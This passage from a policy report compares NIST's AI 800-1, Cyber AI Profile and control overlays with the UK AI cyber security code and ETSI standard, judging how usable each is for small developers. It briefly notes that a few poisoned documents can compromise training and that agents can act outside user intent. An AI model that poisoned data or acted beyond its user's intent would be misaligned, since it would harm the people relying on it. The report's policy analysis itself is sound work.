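The institute removed the thresholds instead. Practice 2.1 now links expected capabilities to safeguards but sets no fixed point at which a developer must act, so it covers roughly half of what the GovAI researchers proposed. When to act still depends on the developer's own "risk tolerance", a term the glossary still doesn't define, although the researchers had asked for a definition. The institute also didn't make safety cases or red lines a practice.

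None of these commenters had asked for this change. Critics on all sides may have persuaded the institute that its thresholds were hard to use, without agreeing on what should replace them.

In a few places, the institute moved the text away from what commenters had requested. The GovAI researchers wanted companies to report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, but the institute narrowed "incidents and hazards" to misuse incidents. MIRI wanted a procedure for quickly withdrawing a model found to be unacceptably dangerous. The first draft's list of safeguards mentioned withdrawing a model that showed "significant" misuse risk, but in the second draft the risk has to be "sufficiently extreme".

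### Requests for detail

Narrow requests did better than demands for new obligations. The GovAI researchers supplied replacement sentences for parts of the draft, including a sentence that added physical security to the plans for preventing theft. The second draft recommends planning for "information security and physical security practices", where the first referred only to security practices. The researchers also wanted the guide to fit with the G7's code of conduct and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. The institute added a suggestion that developers align their transparency reports with both. This is much less than the researchers' proposal that developers of the most capable models adopt a full safety framework, as the Seoul commitments require.

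Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI research institute, recommended telling developers how to make their tests reproducible. The first draft had already called for enough detail to repeat a test. The second draft gives examples of what to record, such as the prompts, the settings used to run the model, and any other models that graded the answers. A small developer could use these examples as a checklist.

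The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed reordering the seven objectives to follow a model's life from before training to after an incident. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) kept the original order but included a diagram showing which stages each objective belongs to. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a way to report misuse after release. The first draft had one practice on reporting to incident databases and another on protecting employees who raised concerns. The second draft widened the practice on employee concerns to cover reports from the public.

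These changes have the most convincing links to particular comments, although someone else could have had the same idea independently. They were also easy to accept. Adding the word "physical" was a small, uncontroversial edit, whereas requiring outside approval of a company's risk threshold would have been a major change of policy.

### Discrimination, outside experts and privacy

In a joint comment on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, and Data & Society, a research institute, objected that it excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false output). They argued that these are inseparable from misuse, because people can deliberately use a model to discriminate or to spread convincing falsehoods (CDT and Data & Society, 2024).

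The harms that the draft did cover also affect some groups more than others. Sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. Safeguards can also be unfair: automated filters often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ+ people, and the two organisations warned that a tool for detecting abusive images might work badly for the same people. A developer who considered only the technical side of misuse could miss these problems.

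The institute did not extend the guide to these risks. In the second draft, it stopped naming them as exclusions and wrote more generally that the guide does not address every important risk. CDT commented again on that draft, this time alone, and accepted that one document could not cover everything. It also thanked the institute for making the limits more explicit, although the second draft described them less specifically than the first.

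CDT and Data & Society had some success in asking that developers consult a wider range of experts, including social scientists, public health specialists and advocacy groups. The second draft recommends consulting relevant experts when designing tests and considering "diversity of perspectives" when choosing a red team. But it also gives less weight to the red team's independence, and in its second comment CDT called for independent experts at several stages, explicitly including social scientists.

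CDT's other main concern in the second round was privacy. People often type sensitive information into a chatbot, so a developer who reads every conversation to catch a few criminals invades everyone else's privacy. CDT recommended methods that show the developer only anonymised and aggregated prompts. Both drafts advise developers to protect privacy while monitoring for misuse, partly by scanning automatically before a person reads anything, but the practice doesn't mention anonymising or aggregating prompts. The institute has not published a later version, so the second-round comments have had no visible effect.

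CDT said that the institute had taken up several of its themes, and particularly welcomed the new advice for other companies in the supply chain. The AI Alliance, SIIA and the GovAI researchers had also asked for such advice. The Alliance hoped to relieve the original developers of work that others could do better, while the GovAI researchers worried that companies adapting a model might remove its safeguards. Because several groups asked for the advice, and for different reasons, its inclusion can't be credited to any one of them.

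### Who takes part

NIST's summary does not break down its 70-odd respondents by type. Sixteen first-round comments on AI 800-1 that organisations published on their own websites give a partial picture:

- **Business groups (4):** SIIA, the AI Alliance, the Frontier Model Forum and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024).
- **Technology organisations (1):** Mozilla, which has a long history in open-source software.
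- **Universities, think tanks and research groups (9):** Stanford HAI, GovAI, MIRI, IAPS, the Center for Data Innovation, TechFreedom, a Mercatus Center fellow, RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), and two Federation of American Scientists staff members, Titus and Langevin (2024), in *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*.
- **Civil-liberties groups (2):** CDT with Data & Society, and EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation.

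None of the sixteen commenters is a small company that develops models. The sample is not representative, because organisations with policy staff are the most likely to publish their comments. A start-up may well have sent NIST a short email that was never published. Open-source developers did have advocates, mostly the Alliance, Mozilla and sympathetic think tanks.

Many of the participants could also reach NIST outside the comment process. CDT, Data & Society, GovAI and OpenPolicy all belonged to the consortium that NIST had set up around the AI Safety Institute. One of the GovAI researchers sat on the consortium's Task Force 5.1, and SIIA urged the AI Safety Institute to work closely with that task force before releasing the guide. In the second round, the Institute for Security and Technology drew on a working group of 20 people from leading AI laboratories, industry, universities and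 civil society. A small firm outside these groups would have seen a draft only when NIST published it.

A later consultation, on the security of AI agents, also drew responses from many established companies. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) lists Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto, Red Hat and Splunk among those that recommended limiting what agents can access and isolating them from other systems. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for isolating agents in virtual machines (simulated computers) rather than in containers, a lighter form of separation. Specialist developers can contribute practical knowledge of this kind, which a general trade body may not have.

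OpenPolicy came closest to representing smaller firms in the consultation on SP 800-218A. It said it wanted innovative companies "of all sizes" to have access to policymakers, and named ten it works with: Armis, HiddenLayer, Lasso, Kiteworks, HUMAN, Finite State, Cranium, InfoSec Global, Merlin Cyber and ThriveDX. It singled out start-ups that specialise in AI security and safety, which it said develop many of the technologies organisations use to meet the government's requirements.

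Those companies have different interests from small developers. If NIST recommends automated compliance checks and real-time threat detection, a security company can sell more of these tools, which are another expense for a five-person developer. OpenPolicy may be right that people cannot keep up with attacks by hand, but its submission is not evidence of what small developers can afford.

### Five weeks to comment

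A 34-day comment period is short for a company without policy staff, especially when two long documents have the same deadline. Spending five minutes on each of the 400 actions in the draft of AI 600-1 would have taken more than 33 hours, or most of a working week. Reviewing SP 800-218A would have taken more time, as would reading the general framework needed to understand it. That is a lot of time for a company of five to spend on voluntary guidance.

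Nobody has to comment on everything, though. An engineer could have spent an hour writing one paragraph to explain that a team of three cannot find a reviewer who did not work on the design, and NIST would have learned something useful. Knowing that the consultation exists and which point is worth making is harder.

Trade associations offer a way round this problem. SIIA can spread the cost of a lawyer and a policy analyst across nearly 400 companies, and its staff monitor NIST's announcements as part of their job. The AI Alliance warned that small firms cannot afford to comply with a patchwork of frameworks and that uncertainty makes it harder for start-ups to attract investment.

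An association represents its small members best when they want the same thing as its large ones. A start-up and Meta can both benefit from guidance that supports open models. But only the start-up urgently needs to know which five of the 94 recommendations to follow first, and neither SIIA nor the AI Alliance asked for such a list.

The GovAI researchers wanted the institute to indicate which practices were most urgent and to let developers of less capable models use "light-touch" versions. They also wanted clearer limits on which models the guide covered. They had counted at least 180 published models with tens of billions of parameters and thought few, if any, posed serious risks. The institute responded in one sentence that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. It did not rank the practices or describe a lighter version, and it kept its old definition of the models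 covered.

A longer comment period would help small developers respond, but probably not enough. The institute allowed 45 days for the first draft of AI 800-1 and 59 for the second, and small developers are still hard to find among the published comments. NIST might learn more by calling twenty small companies and asking each to try three tasks from the draft.

### A testing framework without open comment

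The federal government finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without an open consultation, and had still not published it in September. The public could not compare a draft with the final text, as it can for AI 800-1, or see who had asked for which changes.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this material secret. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one. Speed also matters, because models can change a good deal during a NIST consultation, which may take a year or more.

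But these reasons apply mainly to the tests. The government could withhold the questions and still publish who may take part, what developers have to hand over and what happens if a model does badly. Without that information, a small developer whose model turns out to be unusually capable cannot work out what joining would require. It also had no chance to raise this problem before officials settled the terms.

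## The US cybersecurity profile and control overlays for AI, 2025 to 2026

NIST has drafted the Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays much more openly than the testing framework. Both fit AI into security programmes that organisations already run. The profile describes the results a programme should achieve when AI is involved, and the overlays will set out specific measures, such as how often to scan a model for flaws. Both are voluntary, and NIST had not finished either by early December 2026.

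### Three focus areas

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk of any kind. Version 2.0 has 106 outcomes, grouped under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). An outcome is a result, such as knowing which services the organisation depends on, and each organisation chooses how to achieve it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through these outcomes and adds advice wherever AI makes a difference.

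The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with their data and suppliers. "Defend" covers using AI for the organisation's own security, for example to pick out real attacks from thousands of alerts. "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI, such as a fraudster who clones a manager's voice.

The profile has a far wider audience than SP 800-218A, which is mainly for people who build AI. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined, and their examples include search engines and old-fashioned expert systems. A company can use the profile if it has never trained a model, or even if it uses no AI but receives convincing phishing emails. NIST quotes co-author Barbara Cuthill as saying that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three areas.

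### Priorities for 106 outcomes

Each outcome has three proposed ratings, one per focus area. A 1 marks the most critical outcomes, which organisations should typically address first. A 2 marks the next priority, and a 3 means "foundational", or generally important but less urgent. The ratings do not reflect difficulty. Megas and colleagues call the exercise subjective and expect organisations to adjust the ratings.

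The 318 ratings narrow the work less than a company might hope. Of the first eight outcomes in the draft, four have a 1, the highest rating, in at least one area, and only two have a 3 in all three. A company that ranked each outcome by its highest rating would therefore put half of the eight at the top of its list. It would do better to start with one area, such as Secure, where only two of the eight have a 1.

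Where AI changes nothing, the draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A company with a security programme can then move on to the next outcome. Megas and colleagues assume that every reader has such a programme, so a company without one has to look elsewhere for the standard practices. The phrase also appears beside some of the higher ratings. For example, GV.OC-02, on understanding what stakeholders need, is rated 2 under Thwart, but the draft doesn't explain why AI-enabled attacks make it more urgent.

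According to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), security chiefs were already busy and could use help setting priorities. But four months later, the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) included a note that a future version might drop the ratings. Small teams would probably miss the ratings most, because those teams are least able to work through all 106 outcomes.

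### One outcome in all three areas

Under GV.OC-05, an organisation should understand which services and capabilities it depends on and tell the people concerned. The general advice for AI is that users need to know what a system can and can't do, and the organisation needs guardrails and a backup plan, because AI output is unpredictable. The last column below applies this advice to an imaginary accounting firm.

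| Focus area | Rating | Advice on AI | What the firm might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Identify the business results that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams. Make sure users know how the AI makes decisions, how to spot its mistakes and what to do about them. | Record that monthly tax filings depend on a tool that reads invoices. Teach staff to look for swapped digits, and keep a manual procedure. |
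| Defend | 2 | Identify the defences that rely on AI. Use human checks and confidence thresholds to guard against manipulation, false output and drift (a gradual change in how a model performs). | Let the AI email filter delete a message only when its confidence score is high, and have a person look at doubtful ones. |
| Thwart | 3 | None beyond standard practice. | Keep an ordinary list of the services it depends on. |

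The first row is good advice for a firm of any size, and following it takes an afternoon. The second requires more judgement, because the draft gives no figure for the threshold. The 3 under Thwart is also debatable, because Megas and colleagues themselves warn that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks. If several of the firm's suppliers went down in the same week, the firm would need that list at once.

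### What an overlay does to a control

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, called controls. Each control has a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion of how to apply it. NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

An overlay adapts these controls to one technology or setting. It can add, change or remove controls, fill in values left blank and rewrite the accompanying discussion. NIST already has overlays for high-performance computing and industrial equipment. It expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, so it is adjusting the catalogue instead of starting a new one. NIST says the overlays are optional, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

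The project covers five uses of AI. NIST plans to deal with them in four reports, after an introductory one on method:

| Planned report | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A system that scores job applications |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | An office assistant built on a language model |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | A company that trains a model and stores its weights |
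| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups (two of the five uses) | An agent that books travel, or several that divide up a project |

The overlay for developers, IR 8605C, would connect SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A and AI 800-1. For example, a mapping could link task PS.1.3 in SP 800-218A, which recommends that developers restrict access to model weights, to control AC-06, which limits people and programs to the access they need. A customer that audits its suppliers against SP 800-53 could then accept the same evidence for both the task and the control, so the developer would not have to answer two sets of questions.

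AI 800-1 will probably be harder to map to SP 800-53, because much of it concerns customers who misuse a model that is working properly, while SP 800-53 is mostly about protecting systems and information. IR 8605C is also fourth in NIST's planned order of release, so small developers should not wait for it.

### Scanning a model that screens job applicants

The only overlay text so far is the outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things instead of producing new content. NIST (2026) gives two examples in the outline, a system that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens CVs by predicting which candidates will succeed. The company using the CV system updates the model after interviews and hires.

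NIST works through 11 controls. It changes the discussion in all of them, the requirement in none, and fills in a blank in only one, RA-05, on looking for vulnerabilities:

| Part of RA-05 | General catalogue | Overlay outline |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Monitor and scan systems for vulnerabilities | Unchanged |
| How often | Left to the organisation | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment |
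| Discussion | Covers IT systems in general | Adapt existing tools to machine-learning libraries, model files and computing resources that change frequently |

The new timing improves on the rankings in SP 800-218A, which put retesting after changes above frequent testing, because RA-05 in the outline calls for both. But the outline only partly fills in the blank for timing, since the organisation still has to choose the intervals and decide which changes are significant. For example, a recruitment firm that updates its model every Friday may be unsure whether it also needs a scan every Friday.

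Another of the 11, AC-06, has only a new discussion, but small firms may find it more useful. NIST suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the program that monitors it, each with access only to the data and files it needs. At the recruitment firm, someone who broke into the public application form could then not use the same account to rewrite the training data. Firms that use a large cloud provider can usually set this up without buying anything, and the advice applies just as well to a chatbot.

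### The moderate baseline

NIST assumes that organisations using the overlays already have a cybersecurity programme, a risk management process and the whole moderate baseline from SP 800-53 in place. The overlay adds to these. Six of the 11 worked controls are outside the moderate baseline, and NIST lists another 48 for possible inclusion. Two of the 48 concern voltage regulation and temperature or humidity alarms, which a company that rents its computers would leave to the cloud provider.

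The assumption that an organisation already has the moderate baseline suits a federal agency or a large contractor. A start-up that sells to private customers is unlikely to have it and may never have read SP 800-53. It could still use individual pieces of advice, such as the separate identities in AC-06, but it would be adding AI measures without the basic controls they rely on. For example, strong monitoring of a model helps little if everyone in the office shares the server password.

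NIST recognises the assumption is debatable. It asked readers of the outline for alternatives, put the question first in its workshop session on overlays, and says it will revisit the baseline based on the replies. An overlay that started from the low baseline, or from a short list of basic measures, would reach many more small companies. It would also be longer, because NIST could assume fewer controls were already in place.

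### Drafting by workshop and Slack

NIST has consulted people on these projects at nearly every stage since early 2025, including on text that was still incomplete.

| Date | What NIST did | How outsiders could take part |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Published a concept paper for the profile | Written feedback |
| April 2025 | Held the first workshop | In person or online |
| August 2025 | Published a concept paper for the overlays | Slack and email |
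| August and September 2025 | Held three working sessions, one per focus area | Online |
| 16 December 2025 | Published the preliminary draft of the profile | Written comments for 45 days |
| 8 January 2026 | Published the overlay outline | Slack, or email by 13 February |
| 14 January 2026 | Held the second workshop | Online in the morning, in person only in the afternoon |
| 28 April to 12 May 2026 | Held three more working sessions | Online, or email by 15 May |

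NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that the overlays exist partly because participants in the first workshop asked for practical help. By the spring of 2026, NIST was also proposing changes to the profile in response to comments. It favoured separating the responsibilities of developers, deployers, managers and end users, adding an appendix on the supply chain, and replacing the long printed tables with a spreadsheet that readers could sort and filter. A small team could then display only one of the three focus areas.

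Commenters disagreed about the AI bill of materials, a list of what went into an AI system, such as its model and datasets. Some wanted NIST to specify the minimum contents, while others wanted it to drop the term and concentrate on results. NIST leaned towards specifying minimum contents. This would give small buyers a standard document to request, but it would also add to small suppliers' paperwork.

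A working paper from Soft Armor Labs, *The Framework Was Finished Before the Session Began* (2026), dismisses the sessions as a "legitimation ritual", arguing that NIST had chosen the framework, the baseline and the focus areas before any participant spoke. The criticism is partly fair, since by April 2026 nobody was likely to persuade NIST to abandon the CSF. But the paper overstates its case, because NIST had asked for alternatives to the baseline in January and the overlays grew out of a workshop.

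### What participants said in January 2026

NIST collected more than 1,400 comments from the second workshop and the written consultation on the profile. In a blog post on the workshop, NIST reports that participants supported the profile and wanted help managing risk across an organisation and putting security measures into practice. They thought this help would especially benefit smaller organisations, and others overwhelmed by adopting AI while keeping up their daily security work.

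Participants also wanted more examples, more coverage of agents, and consistent terms across industries. They had trouble testing AI systems and weren't sure who should be responsible for an AI system's effect on security. They thought that, for now, people needed to stay involved in security decisions made with AI.

Participants asked for examples and practical detail, but also warned that very specific guidance would soon be out of date. NIST has sensibly put general outcomes in the profile and details in the overlays, which it can revise separately. But small organisations need the overlays more than the profile, and so far the profile is in draft while the overlays are only an outline for one kind of AI.

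*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), the official account, came out in August. Its abstract lists governance, the profile's stability over time, new points of attack, consistent terms, practical resources and AI-enabled defence among the key themes, but not small organisations. NIST's blog post therefore gives them more prominence than the abstract does, although neither source describes what a small company would need in order to use the profile.

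### Is continuous drafting easier for a small company?

Contributing to the overlays is easy in some ways. An engineer can ask a question on Slack and get an answer from the NIST staff writing the overlay, without first writing a formal letter or reading a hundred pages. The sessions are online, so participants don't have to pay for travel, and people who can't attend can send an email instead. Early comments can also change more because NIST has not yet settled the structure.

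Following the whole process takes more time. The January workshop lasted a full working day, and the three spring sessions ran for three hours each. Meetings between January and May therefore took 17 hours, not counting Slack discussions or the draft profile and discussion essay that NIST (2026) asked participants to read before the spring sessions. Two days after the last session, NIST held a separate workshop on AI incidents. A large company can send a different specialist to each event, but in a company of five the same person would probably attend them all, which would leave less time for customers.

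Access was also uneven. People who joined the January workshop online could watch the presentations, but only those in the building could join the afternoon discussions, including the one on the moderate baseline. NIST prohibited recording in the discussion rooms. The formal summary appeared almost seven months later, after the spring sessions had closed. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), which covers the April 2025 workshop, came out in the same month, 16 months after the event. NIST's blog posts came sooner but had much less detail.

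NIST's opening poll on 12 May asked participants about their sector and the frameworks they used, but not the size of their organisation, so NIST cannot tell from the answers how many small companies took part. NIST (2026) also limited each spring session to 500 people, while more than 6,500 had joined the project's mailing community by the previous December. This is a weaker objection, because many members of such a community only want to receive the emails, and the limit may not have kept anyone out.

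On balance, the new method makes it easier for a small company to contribute once but harder to keep up. A single comment period has a clear deadline and a complete text to judge. With continuous drafting, a company can miss the most important chance to comment. For small companies, that was probably the request for alternatives to the moderate baseline, which was open for initial comments for 36 days, only two more than the consultation on SP 800-218A.

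NIST could keep the Slack channel and also help people who have no time for it by sending out one page every few months with the two or three decisions it is about to make and a date for replies. Until then, most small companies should skip the meetings, wait for the next full draft, and send one email about any parts they cannot carry out. A company that already has strong views on the baseline should write now, since NIST has not yet published a decision.

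### Status in December 2026

NIST had planned to release the profile's next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. NIST's roadmap includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version, so the profile is unlikely to be final until well into 2027. The profile also lacks links to the AI Risk Management Framework, which Megas and colleagues left out because NIST is revising that framework.

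The overlays are further behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it moved the target for the first two reports to between April and June. At the start of December 2026, the January outline was still the newest text on the project page, and NIST had not published any overlay, even as a full public draft. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow, but the delays make that date look optimistic.

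NIST chooses overlay controls by matching them to numbered attacks in the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy. New or changed entries in the draft edition, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026, could therefore require new matches. The draft's separate index of attacks on agents should be most useful for IR 8605D. A company that runs agents could use that index as a list of things to test without waiting for an overlay.

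On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop about AI incidents. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general incident response guidelines and explore new resources to help model developers prepare. In October, NSA (2026) and other agencies released ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent under evaluation acts outside its user's intent, and urged all organisations that use AI to adopt them.

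## The UK code of practice and the European standard built on it

The British government's approach was simpler than NIST's. It put its advice on AI security into one short code of practice and then asked a standards body to turn it into a standard. The text began as international guidelines in 2023, became a European standard in December 2025, and has been voluntary throughout.

### Five versions in two years

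Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work on the original guidelines with the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The law firm Reed Smith reports that 21 other agencies and ministries from around the world took part. The NCSC aimed the guidelines mainly at providers whose AI systems use a hosted model, but the guidelines also apply to systems built from scratch.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then based a draft code of 12 principles on the guidelines. It published the draft in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* and gave the public 86 days to respond, compared with the 34 days NIST allowed for SP 800-218A. The final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles.

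| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2023 | NCSC, CISA and partners publish the guidelines |
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | DSIT consults on the draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes its response, the final code and an implementation guide |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes technical specification TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies consider the text as a European standard |
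| December 2025 | ETSI publishes European standard EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a standards body based in France. The government chose it because industry has a large role there, its standards are free to download, and it usually works fast. It produced the technical specification in less than three months. The European standard took longer because national standards organisations had to vote on it. *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, an article in the trade publication SecurityWorldMarket, says this vote gives the standard more authority.

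The current text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), version 2.1.1 of EN 304 223. It repeats the British code almost word for word but numbers the provisions differently, so provision 8.2 of the code is 5.2.4-2 in the standard. The government promised on the web page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the code to match ETSI's text. As of May 2026, the page listed no update since January 2025. The delay makes little practical difference while the two texts are so close.

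### Thirteen principles from design to disposal

Each principle has between two and nine provisions, 72 in all. The last two columns show how many provisions contain a requirement ("shall") and how many contain only recommendations ("should").

| Stage | Principle | What it involves | Shall | Should only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness | Train staff in AI threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Decide whether AI is needed, assess outside components, limit what the system can access | 8 | 1 |
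| Design | 3. Evaluate threats | Work out who might attack and how, and tell users about unsolved problems | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Make output easy for people to check and override | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Protect assets | List models, data and prompts, and protect the sensitive ones | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure infrastructure | Control access, separate environments, plan for incidents | 5 | 1 |
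| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Test acquired models and justify using poorly documented ones | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Record where training data came from and publish hashes | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Test for security before release | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Explain how the system uses their data and where it can fail | 4 | 1 |
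| Maintenance | 11. Update regularly | Supply security fixes, and have a plan for when none is possible | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Keep logs and look for changes | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Delete them securely | 2 | 0 |

The code is strictest about design, assets and suppliers, and much more lenient about human oversight, testing and monitoring. Under principle 12, for instance, operators must keep logs, but the code only recommends that they read them.

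The newest principle, on disposal, is oddly worded. Provision 13.1 says that a company that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model must securely dispose of it, and ETSI kept that wording in the European standard. The requirement makes sense for a copy left over after a sale, but taken literally, it would also make a company that shares ownership of a model with a partner delete something it still partly owns.

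### The parties

DSIT divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups:

- **Developers** create or adapt a model or system. The group includes both the model producers and the system producers in NIST's terminology.
- **System operators** deploy a model or system in their own infrastructure, or do so for other organisations under contract.
- **Data custodians** control permission to use data, look after its integrity and set the policies for managing it.
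- **End-users** are employees and consumers who use the system.
- **Affected entities** are people and other technologies that the system affects without their necessarily using it.

One organisation can belong to several groups. A three-person team that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer questions about planning rules, and runs it for local architects, is both a developer and a system operator. The team also controls the fine-tuning data, so one member has to act as data custodian. Nearly the whole code applies to them. A company that only resells somebody else's model is probably outside its scope, and so are academics whose systems will never be deployed.

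The definition of affected entities, which ETSI also kept, needs correcting. It refers to those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, presumably meaning those affected indirectly. A job applicant rejected by an AI system is directly affected by it but doesn't use it, so on a literal reading the applicant belongs to no group. This could matter after an attack, because provision 10.3 recommends that companies support end-users and affected entities.

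### "Shall" and "should"

The code is voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the government expects a company that claims to follow the code to meet at least every requirement.

Under provision 7.3, anyone who builds or runs an AI system "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". The planning start-up would have to run some tests itself rather than rely on the results in a model card. The provision doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, so a company could claim to have met it even if its testing was careless.

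Provision 9.2.1 recommends that the same parties use "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems" for security testing. A company that can't afford outside testers may therefore test the product itself and still claim to follow the code. This is easier for a small team to meet than task PW.2.1 in SP 800-218A, which calls for a design reviewer who did not work on the design. But SP 800-218A lets organisations adapt or omit tasks, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

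None of the code's 72 provisions exempts small organisations, but a few leave room for judgement. For example, protection for confidential weights has to be "proportionate" (5.4.2), and system operators may consider cost when they choose controls (3.1.3). DSIT describes the code as an addendum to its code for software vendors, and it expects organisations to follow a third code, on cyber governance. A start-up with no security programme would therefore need to read those two codes as well as the 13 principles in this one.

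### The call for views in numbers

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Among the organisations that gave a location, 54% had their headquarters in Britain and 26% in North America.

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
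| Does the code give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Should the code include anything else? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would the code have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

Support for each of the 12 draft principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

The government did not publish how many small companies took part. The survey asked organisations to choose from four sizes: fewer than 10 employees, 10 to 49, 50 to 499, and 500 or more. The demographic questions were compulsory in the online survey, so the government should have most of the answers.

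Many responses came from trade bodies, which makes the 80% harder to interpret. techUK (2024), which represents British technology companies, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. Each such submission seems to count once in the published percentages, however many companies it represents.

The government also overstated one result, writing that "a majority" found the code detailed enough when the figure was 45%. Even among respondents who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail or guidance. The government cited the level of support as a reason not to add sub-provisions to the code and commissioned an implementation guide instead, but it then added several sub-provisions.

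The government asked for cost data in the consultation, but hardly any respondents supplied it. Organisations mentioned expense, staff time and the difficulty of finding experts. No published figures separate small firms' costs from those of large firms. The closest evidence is that a few respondents, answering another question, agreed with the government that regulation would be burdensome, particularly for smaller companies.

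DSIT nevertheless believes that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. That comparison leaves out how likely an attack is. If a breach would cost a small firm £50,000 and the firm has a 2% chance of one each year, the expected loss is £1,000 a year, which would pay for only a few days of a consultant's time. The firm may still have good reasons to spend more, such as protecting its customers or making sure it could survive a breach, but DSIT's comparison doesn't show that it should.

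### What the government changed

The most visible changes were a new principle on disposal and new names for the parties. "Data controller" became "data custodian" because the old term already has a meaning in data protection law. "Developer" now includes anyone who adapts a model, so a company that only fine-tunes one also has the developer's duties.

Several smaller changes affect the amount of work more.

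| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Shall validate that it won't compromise security | Shall document where it came from and how the model uses it |
| Reviewing training material for staff | Shall review at least every six months | Shall review regularly |
| Awareness of new threats | Developers should update their staff | Organisations shall require all staff to keep up |
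| Restoring a system after an attack | Shall be able to restore a known good state | Should be able to |
| Hashes of model components | Should include them in the documentation | Shall release them with components that others receive |
| Logs | Should log all inputs and outputs | Shall log system and user actions |
| Adversarial testing | Should include red teaming or similar tests | No mention of red teaming |

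The first change is a clear improvement. Souly and colleagues needed so few poisoned documents that a small developer could not check a large web collection well enough to promise it was safe. In the final code, DSIT accepts that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". It requires a record instead, and recommends including the web address and date of collection. The developer can then look up any site later reported as poisoned.

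The change to the provision on restoring a system is harder to justify. A small company can keep a clean backup fairly cheaply, and after an attack it may need that backup more than any other measure in the code of practice.

DSIT describes the provision on logs as "slightly amended", but the amendment turned a recommendation into a requirement. Comparing the two texts directly is a more reliable way to trace other changes, because some provision numbers in the government's response don't match the final code.

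The government rejected requests to cover ethics, bias and safety, which it considers the work of other teams. It also kept all of the requirements voluntary, although a minority of respondents wanted mandatory ones.

### What the implementation guide tells a small organisation

The government commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, and said it would particularly help small and medium-sized enterprises. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, goes through the provisions one at a time and suggests measures for four scenarios:

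1. A chatbot built on another company's model. The examples are a large enterprise, a small retailer, a hospital and a local council.
2. A fraud detection system that a mid-sized software company builds by training an existing model further.
3. A technology company that develops a large multimodal model and sells access to it.
4. A small organisation that develops or adapts an open-access language model, for instance for contract negotiation, legal research or advice to farmers.

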